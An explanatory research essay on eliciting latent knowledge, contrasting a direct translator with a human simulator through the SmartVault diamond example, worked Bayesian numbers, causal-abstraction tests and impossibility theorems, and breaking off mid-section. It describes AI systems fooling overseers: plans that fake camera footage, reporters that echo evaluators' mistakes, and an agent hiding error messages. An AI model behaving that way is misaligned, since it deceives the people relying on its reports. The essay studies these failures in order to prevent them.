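# Translating a human's concepts versus simulating human judgement when mapping an AI's world model to a human's

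## Two ways to fill in a human's variables from an AI's model

An AI system can predict the world well without describing it in human terms. Its internal model may use positions, voltages or quantities that nobody has a word for, while the people who rely on it want to know whether a diamond is still in a room. Answering them requires a mapping that takes a state of the AI's model and assigns a value to each variable in the human's picture of the world. One way to do this is to read off what the AI's model represents about the diamond and restate it in human terms. Another is to work out what the human would see and fill in whatever the human would conclude from it. The two methods give the same values as long as the human would conclude correctly, but different values when the human would be fooled, which is when people most need the answer.

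Researchers call the problem of getting the first kind of answer *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). It involves training an AI to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. A latent variable is one that a person cannot observe and has to infer. Someone who has only a camera feed can see the picture but has to infer where the diamond is, so the diamond's location is latent.

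Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, described this worry before it had its current name, in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In the example there, an AI learns "strawberry" from a person pressing a button, and the concept that best fits the data is whatever gets the button pressed. A companion page, Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), discusses how a goal could be about real patients when the AI sees only pixels. Paul Christiano formalized the problem in posts during 2021, and that December the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which made it widely known. The report's appendix describes Yudkowsky's page as discussing essentially the same counterexample.

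### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and actuators combine in ways too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI uses a *predictor*, a trained model that takes the camera's view so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and produces the video the camera would record if the AI took those actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure looks for the action sequence whose predicted video that model rates highest. People don't have to understand the actions, as long as they can recognise in the video that the diamond in the vault is safe.

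People can't always tell from video whether the diamond is safe. Among the action sequences too complicated for them to follow, some protect the diamond, and others let it be taken but tamper with the camera or leave a fake on the pedestal, so the video looks the same. More cameras would help up to a point, but ARC would rather not depend on people installing sensors faster than a powerful search finds ways around them.

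Yet the missing fact must be in the predictor somewhere. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond after a theft. After the tampering, the picture no longer depends on what is in the room, so a model that ignored the tampering would have got the picture wrong. ARC therefore adds a second trained component, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without learning how the trick works.

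To make precise what the reporter should compute, ARC supposes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each variable depends on the values of its parents. The two nets may have different variables, which is called *ontology mismatch*. The predictor might have one variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, recording what is at that point. The human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A reporter could loop over the points, find the diamond, and set the human's variable to match. ARC calls a reporter that does this for every human variable the *direct translator*, or translator for short.

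The *human simulator* takes much less from the AI's model. It takes only what the human sees, which in ARC's version is the first stretch of video, the action sequence and the predicted second stretch. It then fills in all the other variables by running the human's own inference on these. The result is what the human would believe, which ARC contrasts with what the human should believe. Training on human answers does not by itself determine whether a model learns to translate or to simulate, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general theorem to that effect in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

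### The two maps, written out

Christiano's posts had already put the matter more compactly, without the vault. The human has a world model with four parts:

W = (S, P, Ω, O)

S is the set of possible histories of the world, each a full sequence of events. P is a probability distribution over those histories, covering both how things are likely to start (cars on the road, fish in the ocean) and how they are likely to develop. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as all the videos a camera could record. O is a function from S to Ω that gives what the human would observe in each history.

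The AI has a world model of the same form:

W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′)

Ω is the only symbol without a primed version, because the human and the AI deal with the same videos. Everything else in their models may differ. For example, S might consist of rigid objects that move about, while S′ might consist of small parts that join and separate.

Natural language gets its meaning from the human's side. A function called Answer takes a question q and a probability distribution over S, and returns a reply. Given a distribution that puts nearly all its weight on histories in which the diamond stays put, Answer("Is the diamond in the vault?", ...) comes out as "almost certainly". To ask the AI anything, one therefore needs a way from S′ to S. Christiano calls the intended one c. It takes each state of the AI's model to the state of the human's model that represents the same situation, by grouping parts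 into objects, say, or re-sorting plants into the human's categories. With c in hand, the intended way to answer a question after observing ω is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. We first use the AI's model to infer which of the AI's states could have produced the observation ω, and with what probabilities. We then use c to map each of those states into S, keeping its probability, and read the answer off the resulting distribution over S.

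The rival formula is shorter:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here c has disappeared, and so has P′. The human's model does all the inference. The AI's model still has a job, since somebody has to predict ω before the camera records it, but that is its only job. Put those two steps together, predicting the observation and then inferring from it as the human would, and the result is a second map from the AI's states to the human's, which Christiano writes c*:

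c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The translator, c, maps a state to a single state, while the simulator, c*, maps a state to a probability distribution, because a single video is usually compatible with many histories.

The more important difference is that c* depends on the state s′ only through the observation O′(s′). If g(ω) denotes the human's conclusion P(s | O(s) = ω), then c*(s′) = g(O′(s′)). So if two states s′₁ and s′₂ of the AI's model lead to the same observation, O′(s′₁) = O′(s′₂), then c*(s′₁) = c*(s′₂), however else the states differ. Anything the AI's model represents that doesn't show up on camera therefore can't affect the human's variables through c*. A better predictor doesn't change this, because it improves the forecast of the video but leaves g the same.

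These formulas assume an ideal human who applies Bayes' rule without error. Real people make mistakes in reasoning, and a map fitted to their answers would reproduce those mistakes too. But the simulator gives wrong answers even with an ideal human, because that human is reasoning correctly from bad evidence.

The translator is also imperfect. If the AI's model contains bacteria and the human's contains only "Alice is sick", then c has to drop the detail about which bacteria live where, and their later behavior will look like noise to the human. But c is still meant to give a correct value for each variable the human does have.

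### The example in numbers

A vault with three variables is enough to show all this. In the AI's model:

- D = 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and 0 if it is gone;
- T = 1 if a screen showing a diamond stands before the camera;
- V = 1 if the camera shows a diamond, so that V = D or T.

The human's model has the same shape, with a vaguer idea of what can go wrong:

- D_H = 1 if the diamond is in the vault;
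- F_H = 1 if the camera misleads, meaning that it would show a diamond whether or not there was one;
- V_H = 1 if the camera shows a diamond, so that V_H = D_H or F_H.

Before looking, the human gives the diamond a 90% chance of being there (P(D_H = 1) = 0.9) and the camera a 1% chance of misleading (P(F_H = 1) = 0.01), and treats the two as independent. The translator sets D_H to the value of D and F_H to the value of T. The simulator applies Bayes' rule to the human's priors, given V.

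| AI's state | Camera | Translator c | Simulator c*: chance that D_H = 1 | Simulator c*: chance that F_H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0, T = 0 | V = 0 | D_H = 0, F_H = 0 | 0% | 0% |
| D = 1, T = 0 | V = 1 | D_H = 1, F_H = 0 | 99.9% | 1.1% |
| D = 0, T = 1 | V = 1 | D_H = 0, F_H = 1 | 99.9% | 1.1% |
| D = 1, T = 1 | V = 1 | D_H = 1, F_H = 1 | 99.9% | 1.1% |

The third row is the theft. The diamond is gone, the screen is up, and the translator gives D_H = 0. The simulator puts the chance that the diamond is there at

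P(D_H = 1 | V_H = 1) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.9 / 0.901 ≈ 99.9%

The human starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the diamond. A real diamond always produces the picture, and an empty vault produces it one time in a hundred, so seeing the picture multiplies the odds by a hundred, to 900 to 1. The last three rows of the simulator's columns are identical because V = 1 in all of them.

Trusting the camera less would not correct the human's conclusion. If the camera misleads with probability f instead of 1%, the chance of a diamond given the picture is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1f). This is still 94.7% at f = 0.5, and at f = 1 it is 90%, the human's estimate before seeing the picture. Distrust can at most make the picture worthless as evidence, so it never leads the human to infer the theft that the AI's model represents.

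The human also has the concept of a rigged camera, represented by F_H in the human's model. The true situation, in which there is no diamond and the camera is misleading, has a probability of 0.001/0.901, or about 0.1%, so the human has good reason to consider it unlikely. This example differs from cases in which the AI's model contains things for which the human has no concept.

The fourth row matters for choosing test questions. A screen stands in front of the camera, and a real diamond sits behind the screen. The simulator is right about the diamond by luck, but it wrongly assigns only a 1.1% probability to the camera being misleading, where the translator's answer is a definite yes. If we take the more probable value as each map's answer, the two maps disagree about the diamond in one of the four states and about the camera in two.

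The disagreement becomes harmful when a search procedure uses the answers to choose between plans. Suppose plan A guards the diamond but fails 5% of the time, leaving the vault visibly empty, while plan B lets the diamond go and puts up the screen, which always works. If the translator scores the plans, plan A has a 95% chance of ending with the diamond in the vault and plan B has none. If the simulator scores them, plan A gets 0.95 × 99.9%, about 94.9%, and plan B gets 99.9%, so the search picks plan B. This can happen without anyone building in a preference for deception, because the score depends on the picture and faking the picture is more reliable than protecting the diamond.

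### Interventions, clusters and commutation

So far the two models are lists of states with probabilities attached. Several proposals for telling c from c* also require predicting what would happen if somebody intervened and changed something. The standard tool for this is a causal model, which *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and an equation for every variable whose value the model determines. Values set outside the model are the background. In the vault, the background fixes D and T, and the equation V = D or T determines V. Adding a probability distribution over the background values makes the model probabilistic.

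An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the AI's model, do(T = 1) corresponds to carrying in the screen. V becomes 1 and D keeps its value. The intervention do(V = 1) is more like feeding a stored picture into the camera's cable. V becomes 1, but D and T keep their values because the equation determines V from them, not the other way around.

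When the human observes V_H = 1, the chance of a diamond rises from 90% to 99.9%, because a diamond is the most likely cause of the picture. But if someone intervenes to set V_H = 1, the picture is not evidence about the room, so the chance stays at 90%.

The next question is when one causal model counts as a coarser version of another. Beckers and Halpern use an election. The detailed model has 99 voters and two advertisements that a campaign can run or not run. The coarse model replaces the voters with three groups of 33, records only each group's total, and replaces the exact number of votes in favour with a variable for who won. Members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. Now run an advertisement. One can run it in the detailed model, let all 99 people vote, and add up each group afterwards. Or one can go to the coarse model first and run the advertisement there.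 If both routes always end in the same place, the map between the models *commutes* with the intervention. For a fixed setting u of the background values, the condition is

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), m(i))

where M_L is the detailed (low-level) model, M_H the coarse (high-level) one, i an intervention in the first and m(i) its counterpart in the second, τ the map on states, and τ_U the map on background values. On the left one intervenes and then maps. On the right one maps and then intervenes. When the condition holds for all the interventions of interest, the coarse model is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one.

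The two routes can easily give different results. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the detailed model gives an object's mass, velocity and height, and the coarse one gives its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. If all three quantities start at 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81. Doubling the mass and then mapping gives energies of 1 and 19.62. But "double the mass" has no counterpart in a model that contains only energies. Any mass above zero is compatible with any pair of energies, given a suitable velocity and height, so the nearest thing to a counterpart is to do nothing, which leaves the energies at 0.5 and 9.81. Beckers and Halpern repair the example by permitting only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together.

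That repair points to a weakness in the condition, which is only as demanding as the list of allowed interventions. In Beckers and Halpern's example, X₂ copies X₁ in one model, and the two variables are unrelated in the other. If the first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, each model passes as a version of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore let the map on states determine which interventions correspond, instead of leaving the choice free. An intervention in the detailed model then has a counterpart only if the detailed states compatible with it map onto exactly the states compatible with some intervention in the coarse model. Fixing all 33 votes in a group qualifies because it fixes the group's total and nothing else, while fixing a single vote doesn't qualify because it only narrows the range of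 possible totals.

In the election, each coarse variable draws on its own set of detailed variables, called a *cluster*, and no two clusters overlap. Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction *constructive* when the detailed variables divide up this way, with one cluster for each coarse variable and possibly some variables left over, which are dropped. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as a central and perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction. Values can also form clusters, as *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) explains. For example, a million different positions of the diamond may all map to the value "inside the SmartVault". Both kinds of grouping have to respect causes and effects. Replacing three variables with their sum is safe only if all settings with the same sum lead to the same outcome.

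It is less clear whether every good abstraction comes from clusters. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that it does, up to technical conditions, provided the abstraction allows every intervention on the coarse variables. Wentworth doubts this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, which withdraws one counterexample and offers a second. In the second, a model stores its variables in scrambled order, and an extra variable records the scrambling. Unscrambling them gives a sensible coarse model, but every coarse variable depends on the extra variable, so they can't come from separate clusters. An AI that stored the fact about the diamond in different places for different inputs would present the same difficulty.

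The small vault has none of these complications. Under the translator, D alone determines D_H, T alone determines F_H and V alone determines V_H, with no variables left over, and the two models have the same equations. The simulator determines all three human variables from V. Christiano had already suggested in 2021 that a commutation condition might favour c over c*, but said he could not see how to learn the AI's side of the condition without going through c*.

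## The view that agreement with human answers cannot separate the two maps

The simplest way to try to get a translator is to collect questions that people can answer confidently and train the reporter to give the same answers, in the hope that it will also answer correctly where nobody can check. Christiano's 2021 post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* calls this the naive strategy. After seven years of talking to machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists expected sufficiently capable models to generalize this way.

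Christiano and colleagues try the strategy on the SmartVault, using training scenes in which a weak AI operates the building and people can spot any tampering. Their objection has two cases. In the first, the human answers contain no errors, so the translator and the simulator agree with all of them. The *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce, measures how far the reporter's answers are from the human ones, so it is the same for both maps. In the small vault this happens whenever training includes only scenes without a screen (T = 0). The camera then shows a diamond exactly when there is one, and each map's more probable answer is correct. Adding more such scenes does not help distinguish the maps.

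If the human answers contain errors, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator. Suppose the data has 999 ordinary scenes and one theft, in which the screen fools the person into answering that the diamond is there. The translator disagrees with the human answer in that one scene, while the simulator matches all thousand. More data of the same kind would add to the evidence against the translator.

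Replacing the loss function doesn't solve this problem. For example, if people graded the reporter's answers instead of supplying their own, the reporter could still follow a policy of giving whatever answer gets the best grade. Christiano's post calls this the *instrumental policy*, and it fails wherever the graders can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

### Which errors matter

Human errors favour the simulator only if a model can predict them. If a person presses the wrong button in a random 2% of scenes, the true answer is still the best prediction of the button in every scene.

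Many labelling errors may be predictable, even ones that look like accidents. In Arbital's strawberry example, the person labelling objects slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. An AI that knows about the peel can fit that label better by expecting more "strawberry" labels when there is a peel on the floor. The label comes at the end of a causal chain that runs from the strawberry through the person's eyes and judgement to the button they press. A concept near the end of the chain, such as which button the person will press, can therefore account for errors introduced along the way, which the concept of a strawberry can't. So the more an AI understands about the people who label its data, the more of their errors it can predict.

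Christiano and colleagues still treat errors as the lesser problem. If something else about training favoured the translator when the two maps matched the human answers equally well, it would also outweigh a small number of errors. A reporter that needed only 10,000 training examples could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But they suspect that a reporter may need far more data. Getting a billion examples without a mistake would require an error rate of around one in a billion.

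They suggest several ways to get closer. One is a more forgiving loss, which ignores arbitrary choices of wording and penalizes the reporter's answer only if a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative. Another is to find the few examples that most push the reporter towards simulation, and check or discard them. Helping people judge better would also reduce errors. But removing every error from the training data would only make the two maps tie again.

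### A tie in what people value

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a related result about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's choices between pairs of outputs. They asked whether those choices reveal what people value when the people choosing see only part of what happened.

Let G(s) be the value a person places on a history s, and let B(s | o) be the probability the person gives to that history after observing o. The person compares two observations by their expected values, and the expected value of o is

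Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

Even with unlimited comparisons, we can learn only the differences between these sums. If we change the value of each history s by some amount G′(s), and the changes average to zero under the person's beliefs for every observation, the person will make the same choices. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons determine the true values only up to such changes, plus a constant. They use the term *ambiguity* for the changes of this kind that could arise from adding up rewards over time.

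In the vault example, a human who has seen the picture of a diamond gives probability 0.891/0.901 to an ordinary safe diamond and 0.001/0.901 to a theft hidden by a misleading camera. Raising the value of the hidden theft by 891 and lowering the value of the safe diamond by 1 cancel out in expected value, so every comparison between observations stays the same. The human's choices are therefore compatible with a set of values on which the hidden theft is the best possible outcome.

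Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI that installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI used the command that would have hidden a failure, so the feedback reveals only an average value for the two cases. Partial observation doesn't always leave such an ambiguity. In another of their examples, no assignment of rewards to individual steps could produce the one change that the person's beliefs would hide, so the ambiguity disappears. When it remains, no learning algorithm can pick out the true values without further assumptions or a built-in preference for some solutions over others. This is true even though Lang and colleagues assume the algorithm knows exactly what the person would believe after each observation, which is more than ordinary training on answers provides.

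### Latent variables, truth and honesty

Friedl and colleagues prove results about the reporter's own task of stating facts. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal models with added variables for an agent's decisions and for utilities, which score the outcome. Arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when deciding.

The introductory example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The AI's answer is the decision D, and the score for the answer is the utility U. Sunshine, Y, affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly, so it is latent for both. A variable can also be latent for one party and observable for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet was latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through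 a telescope in September 1846.

Eliciting latent knowledge concerns variables that the people asking the questions don't observe. Developers can't score an answer about sunshine by comparing it with the actual sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U. Any training score has to depend on what the developers observe.

This raises the question of what the developers should want to reward. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of Y. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. Writing P_A for probabilities in the agent's model and x for what the agent observes, the answer y is honest when

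P_A(Y = y | x) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | x) for every possible value ŷ

A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is false, for lack of information. A referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so ignores their correct reports, will also sometimes make honest calls that are false, but because of a bad model of the world.

Developers can check at least some answers for truth, but they usually can't look up an AI's beliefs, so it would help if truthful and honest answers were the same. Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions under which an agent's honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The first is that the agent is *in a position to correctly guess* Y, which means that its observations single out one most probable value of Y in the accurate model of the world, and that this value is almost certainly the true one. The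 second is that the agent is capable enough.

The proof relies on a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The theorem concerns an agent's *regret*, the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. If regret stays low under every intervention in a large set of interventions on the environment, anyone who knows how the agent's decisions are scored can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's policies. They do this by presenting the agent with mixtures of interventions and recording the proportions at which its best decision changes. These switching points determine the probabilities in the model, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the regret.

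Friedl and colleagues work out how this error affects the probability of Y given what the agent observes. The accurate model assigns the true value a probability of 1, so a sufficiently capable agent must assign it a probability above one half. The true value is then the agent's best guess, so an agent that reports its best guess also reports the truth.

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision affects its score but nothing else that the score depends on. Answering questions is such a task. Operating a vault is not, although Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to such cases. The theorem also excludes some finely tuned environments. For instance, if a variable changes how much the score fluctuates but not its average, one cannot learn about that variable from the agent's choices. In the exact version, which applies to agents with no regret, the method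 recovers only variables that influence the score, directly or through other variables.

### Simulating the evaluator

Theorem 4.1 makes rewarding true answers look promising, but in practice developers reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true. Friedl and colleagues add a variable E to the diagram for the answer the evaluator thinks is right. The agent scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the answer it expects from the evaluator is an *evaluation simulator*, which generalizes ARC's human simulator by allowing any checking procedure in place of the human.

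In the main example, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI learns to predict correctness. Suppose the engineer never notices a certain kind of overflow bug. Of a thousand pieces of code, thirty have this bug and no other, so the engineer labels all thirty as correct. Judged against the engineer's labels, an AI that reports its own best guess about correctness scores 970, while an AI that predicts the labels scores 1,000.

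Theorem 5.1 generalizes this. An evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict sometimes differs from the most probable truth:

the y that maximizes P(E = y | x) ≠ the y that maximizes P(Y = y | x)

If this happens anywhere in training, every *robustly capable* agent, meaning one whose policy is optimal under every distribution in question, is a dishonest evaluation simulator. This follows because the score depends only on agreement with the evaluator. The optimal answer is therefore the evaluator's most probable verdict, which is wrong on the overflow bugs.

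Showing that the answer is dishonest and not just mistaken takes a further step, because the agent's own model might contain the same mistake as the engineer's. To rule this out, Friedl and colleagues appeal to the result behind Theorem 4.1, which requires the agent to be in a position to guess Y correctly. They could have used Richens and Everitt's theorem more directly. An agent with no regret has an accurate model of the variables that influence its score, so its guess about such a variable is the best its observations allow, even if it is sometimes wrong. Both arguments require the agent to be competent across a wide range of interventions, whereas copying the engineer's errors requires only a good score in training.

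Theorem 5.2 deals with an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. Suppose the engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle failures in code written to deceive. Two goals then fit the training data equally well, saying whether the code is correct and saying what the engineer would say. An agent that always pursues the second goal, with a perfectly accurate model of the world, gets a perfect score in training. On the deceptive code, it gives the engineer's wrong answer even though its model represents the failure.

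By the theorem, a training strategy may produce this agent if the strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on the training data. Friedl and colleagues derive the theorem from a more general lemma about any two goals that have the same optimal policies in training but lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. The lemma doesn't require the agent to answer questions.

Economists and statisticians can elicit honest reports with a *proper scoring rule*, which pays forecasters based on their stated probabilities and the actual outcome, so that they do best by stating what they believe. But this method requires someone to observe the outcome, and it assumes the forecaster already wants the payment. Training shapes the AI's dispositions, and the developers need honest answers in cases where they will never learn the outcome and no reward will follow.

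### How much the theorems rule out

The two impossibility results differ in strength. Theorem 5.1 applies to every agent that gets the best possible score from a predictably mistaken evaluator. Its weak point is the assumption that training optimizes only for that score. If the training objective also includes a penalty on the form of the map, the best agent overall may give up a little agreement with the evaluator. Christiano and colleagues hope for this margin of error.

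Theorem 5.2 shows only that a strategy *may* produce a simulator, and the definition of indifference makes this weaker than it sounds. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. If we assume that a strategy is indifferent between all agents that do well in training, and show that a simulator is one of them, the conclusion follows. The theorem gives no probability. It would hold for a strategy that produced a simulator once in a million runs, and for one that never did but whose developers couldn't know that.

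Theorem 5.2 covers fewer strategies than Friedl and colleagues' summary suggests. They say it rules out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, but a strategy can score behaviour alone without being indifferent in their sense. Two neural networks trained on the same answers with the same loss can generalize differently because of their architecture or initial weights. If developers had good reason to think their training procedure favoured translators, the theorem would not apply to it.

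ARC gives an example where almost everyone would accept such a reason. A reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", also fits any training data collected in another year. Christiano and colleagues set it aside because they expect ordinary regularization, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions, to prevent it. Endless absurd rules fit any finite set of answers, so a tie on the training data isn't enough to make a rival worrying. The simulator is a more serious rival because predicting what people would say is a natural thing for a model to learn, and may be simpler than translating. The argument from equal loss therefore also needs a claim about what training tends to find, and Friedl and colleagues don't offer one.

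Strategies that look inside the model more clearly avoid this problem. In Friedl and colleagues' framework, the training score can depend only on variables in the environment that the developers observe. If developers could also measure how the AI computes its answers, an honest agent and a simulator could get different scores while giving identical answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which study a model's internal workings, to provide such feedback.

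Two other proposals change what the model is trained to do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality and tells the model which quality applies, so that people can later request the judgement of an ideal evaluator. This gives the model a trend to extrapolate, which plain matching of answers does not. Still, training can include only evaluators who exist, so "what an ideal evaluator would say" and "what the best of these evaluators would say" may fit the data equally well. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has the predictor treat statements of fact differently from statements about what somebody would say, and requires its statements about latent variables to improve its predictions. That requirement goes beyond agreement with human answers, so it could help to separate the two maps, but the paper presents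 the method as only a partial remedy, for knowledge that the model can put into words.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI's model and the real environment have the same variables, and that questions refer to these variables unambiguously, so ontology mismatch can't arise. The translator only has to report the most probable value of an existing variable, and doesn't have to work out which points in space make up a diamond. The impossibility results show that the two maps tie even in this easy setting. Theorem 4.1 depends on the assumption because, if nothing in the AI's model corresponds to the variable in the question, the definition of honesty specifies no answer to compare with the truth. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be in that case.

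## The view that interventions can separate them

Two maps that give the same answers in every case people can check may still differ in how their answers change. Suppose a screen is already in front of the camera when a robber takes the diamond from behind it. The translator's answer about the diamond changes, but the simulator's doesn't, because the camera's picture stays the same. Several proposals use differences like this to tell the maps apart without anyone having to know where the diamond is.

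### Neighbouring states

Christiano's 2021 version of the argument compares two situations. In the first, there is a cat in the room, which the human's model represents as the state REAL and the AI's model as REAL′. In the second, someone has hacked the camera to show a cat, which the two models represent as FAKE and FAKE′. The translator c maps REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, while the simulator c* maps both AI states to REAL.

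It may be hard to tell from these two assignments alone which map is correct, but the neighbouring states provide more evidence. In states close to REAL′, the cat is somewhere slightly different. In states close to FAKE′, the hack works differently, and in some of them it only partly works and something in the picture looks wrong. The translator maps all the hacked states to states near FAKE. The simulator maps FAKE′ to REAL but maps a botched hack to a state near FAKE, so a small change in the AI's state makes the simulator's output jump. Christiano hoped to find the translator by requiring the map to be continuous.

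In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ELK proposals, and Sam Marks won one for the same idea. Its *ELK prize results* illustrates the idea with a series of robberies in which the robbers put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. Putting up the screen takes one second in the first attempt, and the time halves with each later attempt. In the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can notice it. The ninth and tenth attempts differ by about two thousandths of a second, and the translator describes them almost identically. The simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and that it is safe in the tenth.

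Penalizing such jumps requires a measure of how much the world has changed. The distance between the predictor's internal activations may not work, because the predictor may not store similar situations in similar ways. If it describes the world in sentences, for example, inserting "not" changes the text slightly but the situation a lot. The translator would then be highly discontinuous, and some simulators could be smoother. Training the predictor to use a more continuous representation doesn't clearly help, because the world itself can be discontinuous. A slight change in a ball's momentum can make an abrupt difference to where it is a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center found no definition of continuity under which the translator was reliably more continuous than the simulators.

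### Making the same change in both models

Christiano also doubted that continuity was quite the right property, and proposed a condition that doesn't require a measure of distance. Let t be a change that people can describe in words, such as the camera turning a little to the left. Let f′(t, s′) be the state that results from making this change to s′ in the AI's model, and f(t, s) the state that results from making it to s in the human's model. The condition is

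c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

This is the commutation condition from causal abstraction, where c is the map on states, f′ is the intervention in the detailed model and f is the corresponding intervention in the coarse model.

To apply it to the small vault, let the simulator output only its most probable state. Then D_H = 1, F_H = 0 and V_H = 1 whenever the camera shows a diamond, and all three are 0 otherwise. Removing the diamond is do(D = 0) in the AI's model and do(D_H = 0) in the human's.

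If there is no screen, removing the diamond leaves a visibly empty vault. Both maps then give zeros for all three human variables, whether one intervenes or maps first, so both commute with the intervention.

Now suppose the diamond is in the vault behind a screen. After do(D = 0), the AI's model contains a screen and a picture of a diamond, but no diamond. The translator maps this to D_H = 0, F_H = 1, V_H = 1, and mapping before the intervention gives the same result. The simulator's result depends on the order. If it maps after the intervention, its output is based on the picture and is D_H = 1, F_H = 0, V_H = 1. If it maps first, it again starts with a diamond and a working camera, but do(D_H = 0) then removes both the diamond and the picture, which gives D_H = 0, F_H = 0, V_H = 0.

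The table shows these two cases and three more. Each triple gives the diamond, the screen or misleading camera, and the picture, in that order.

| Start | Intervention in the AI's model | Translator, either route | Simulator: intervene, then map | Simulator: map, then intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | do(D = 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | do(D = 0) | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
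| 0, 1, 1 | do(D = 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | do(T = 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | do(V = 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The most useful interventions change a latent variable but leave the observation, and therefore the simulator's output, fixed. The simulator can commute with such an intervention only if the human's model predicts that the intervention won't change the state the simulator has already given. This happens in the third row, where someone puts a diamond back behind the screen and the simulator's output already had it there. In the second and fourth rows, the human's model predicts a change, so the simulator fails. The last row is the reverse case, in which the simulator wrongly infers a diamond from the stored picture in the camera's cable.

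Without the rounding, the simulator would fail slightly even in the first row. If it maps first, it keeps a 1.1% chance that the camera is misleading, so after do(D_H = 0) the human's model still gives a 1.1% chance of a picture, while the AI's model gives none. A reporter that states only its most probable answer doesn't show this gap.

When the latent variable changes, the answers must change in the right way, not just change. Some contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, since the simulator's answers can't vary while the picture stays the same. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that the human considers possible. In the small vault, such a reporter would answer "no diamond" for about one picture in 900, whether or not there was a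 diamond. Commutation rules out this reporter because it requires the answer to be "no diamond" every time someone removes the diamond.

In practice, researchers measure how closely commutation holds. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an approximate version that requires a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic to summarize the results. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), the usual procedure for neural networks is to measure how well the two sides of the condition agree over a distribution of interventions.

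The choice of distribution can hide the difference between the two maps. If researchers test do(D = 0) in randomly chosen scenes and one scene in a thousand has a screen, the rounded simulator agrees 99.9% of the time. A comment on *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* gives a good reason to weight interventions by how likely they are: nobody needs the concept of temperature to behave well when half a room freezes and the other half burns. But a search for plans that look good may select the tampering that was rare in testing, so a test for the vault should give hidden changes much more weight than they have in ordinary scenes.

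The small vault makes the test look better than it is, because the human's model already includes the possibility of a misleading camera and the table takes for granted which interventions correspond. Relaxing these assumptions leads to the next three problems, which are worked out from the definitions rather than measured in trained models.

### When the human's model leaves out the screen

Suppose the human has never considered that a camera could mislead. The human's model then has no F_H, and its only equation is V_H = D_H, so the camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one.

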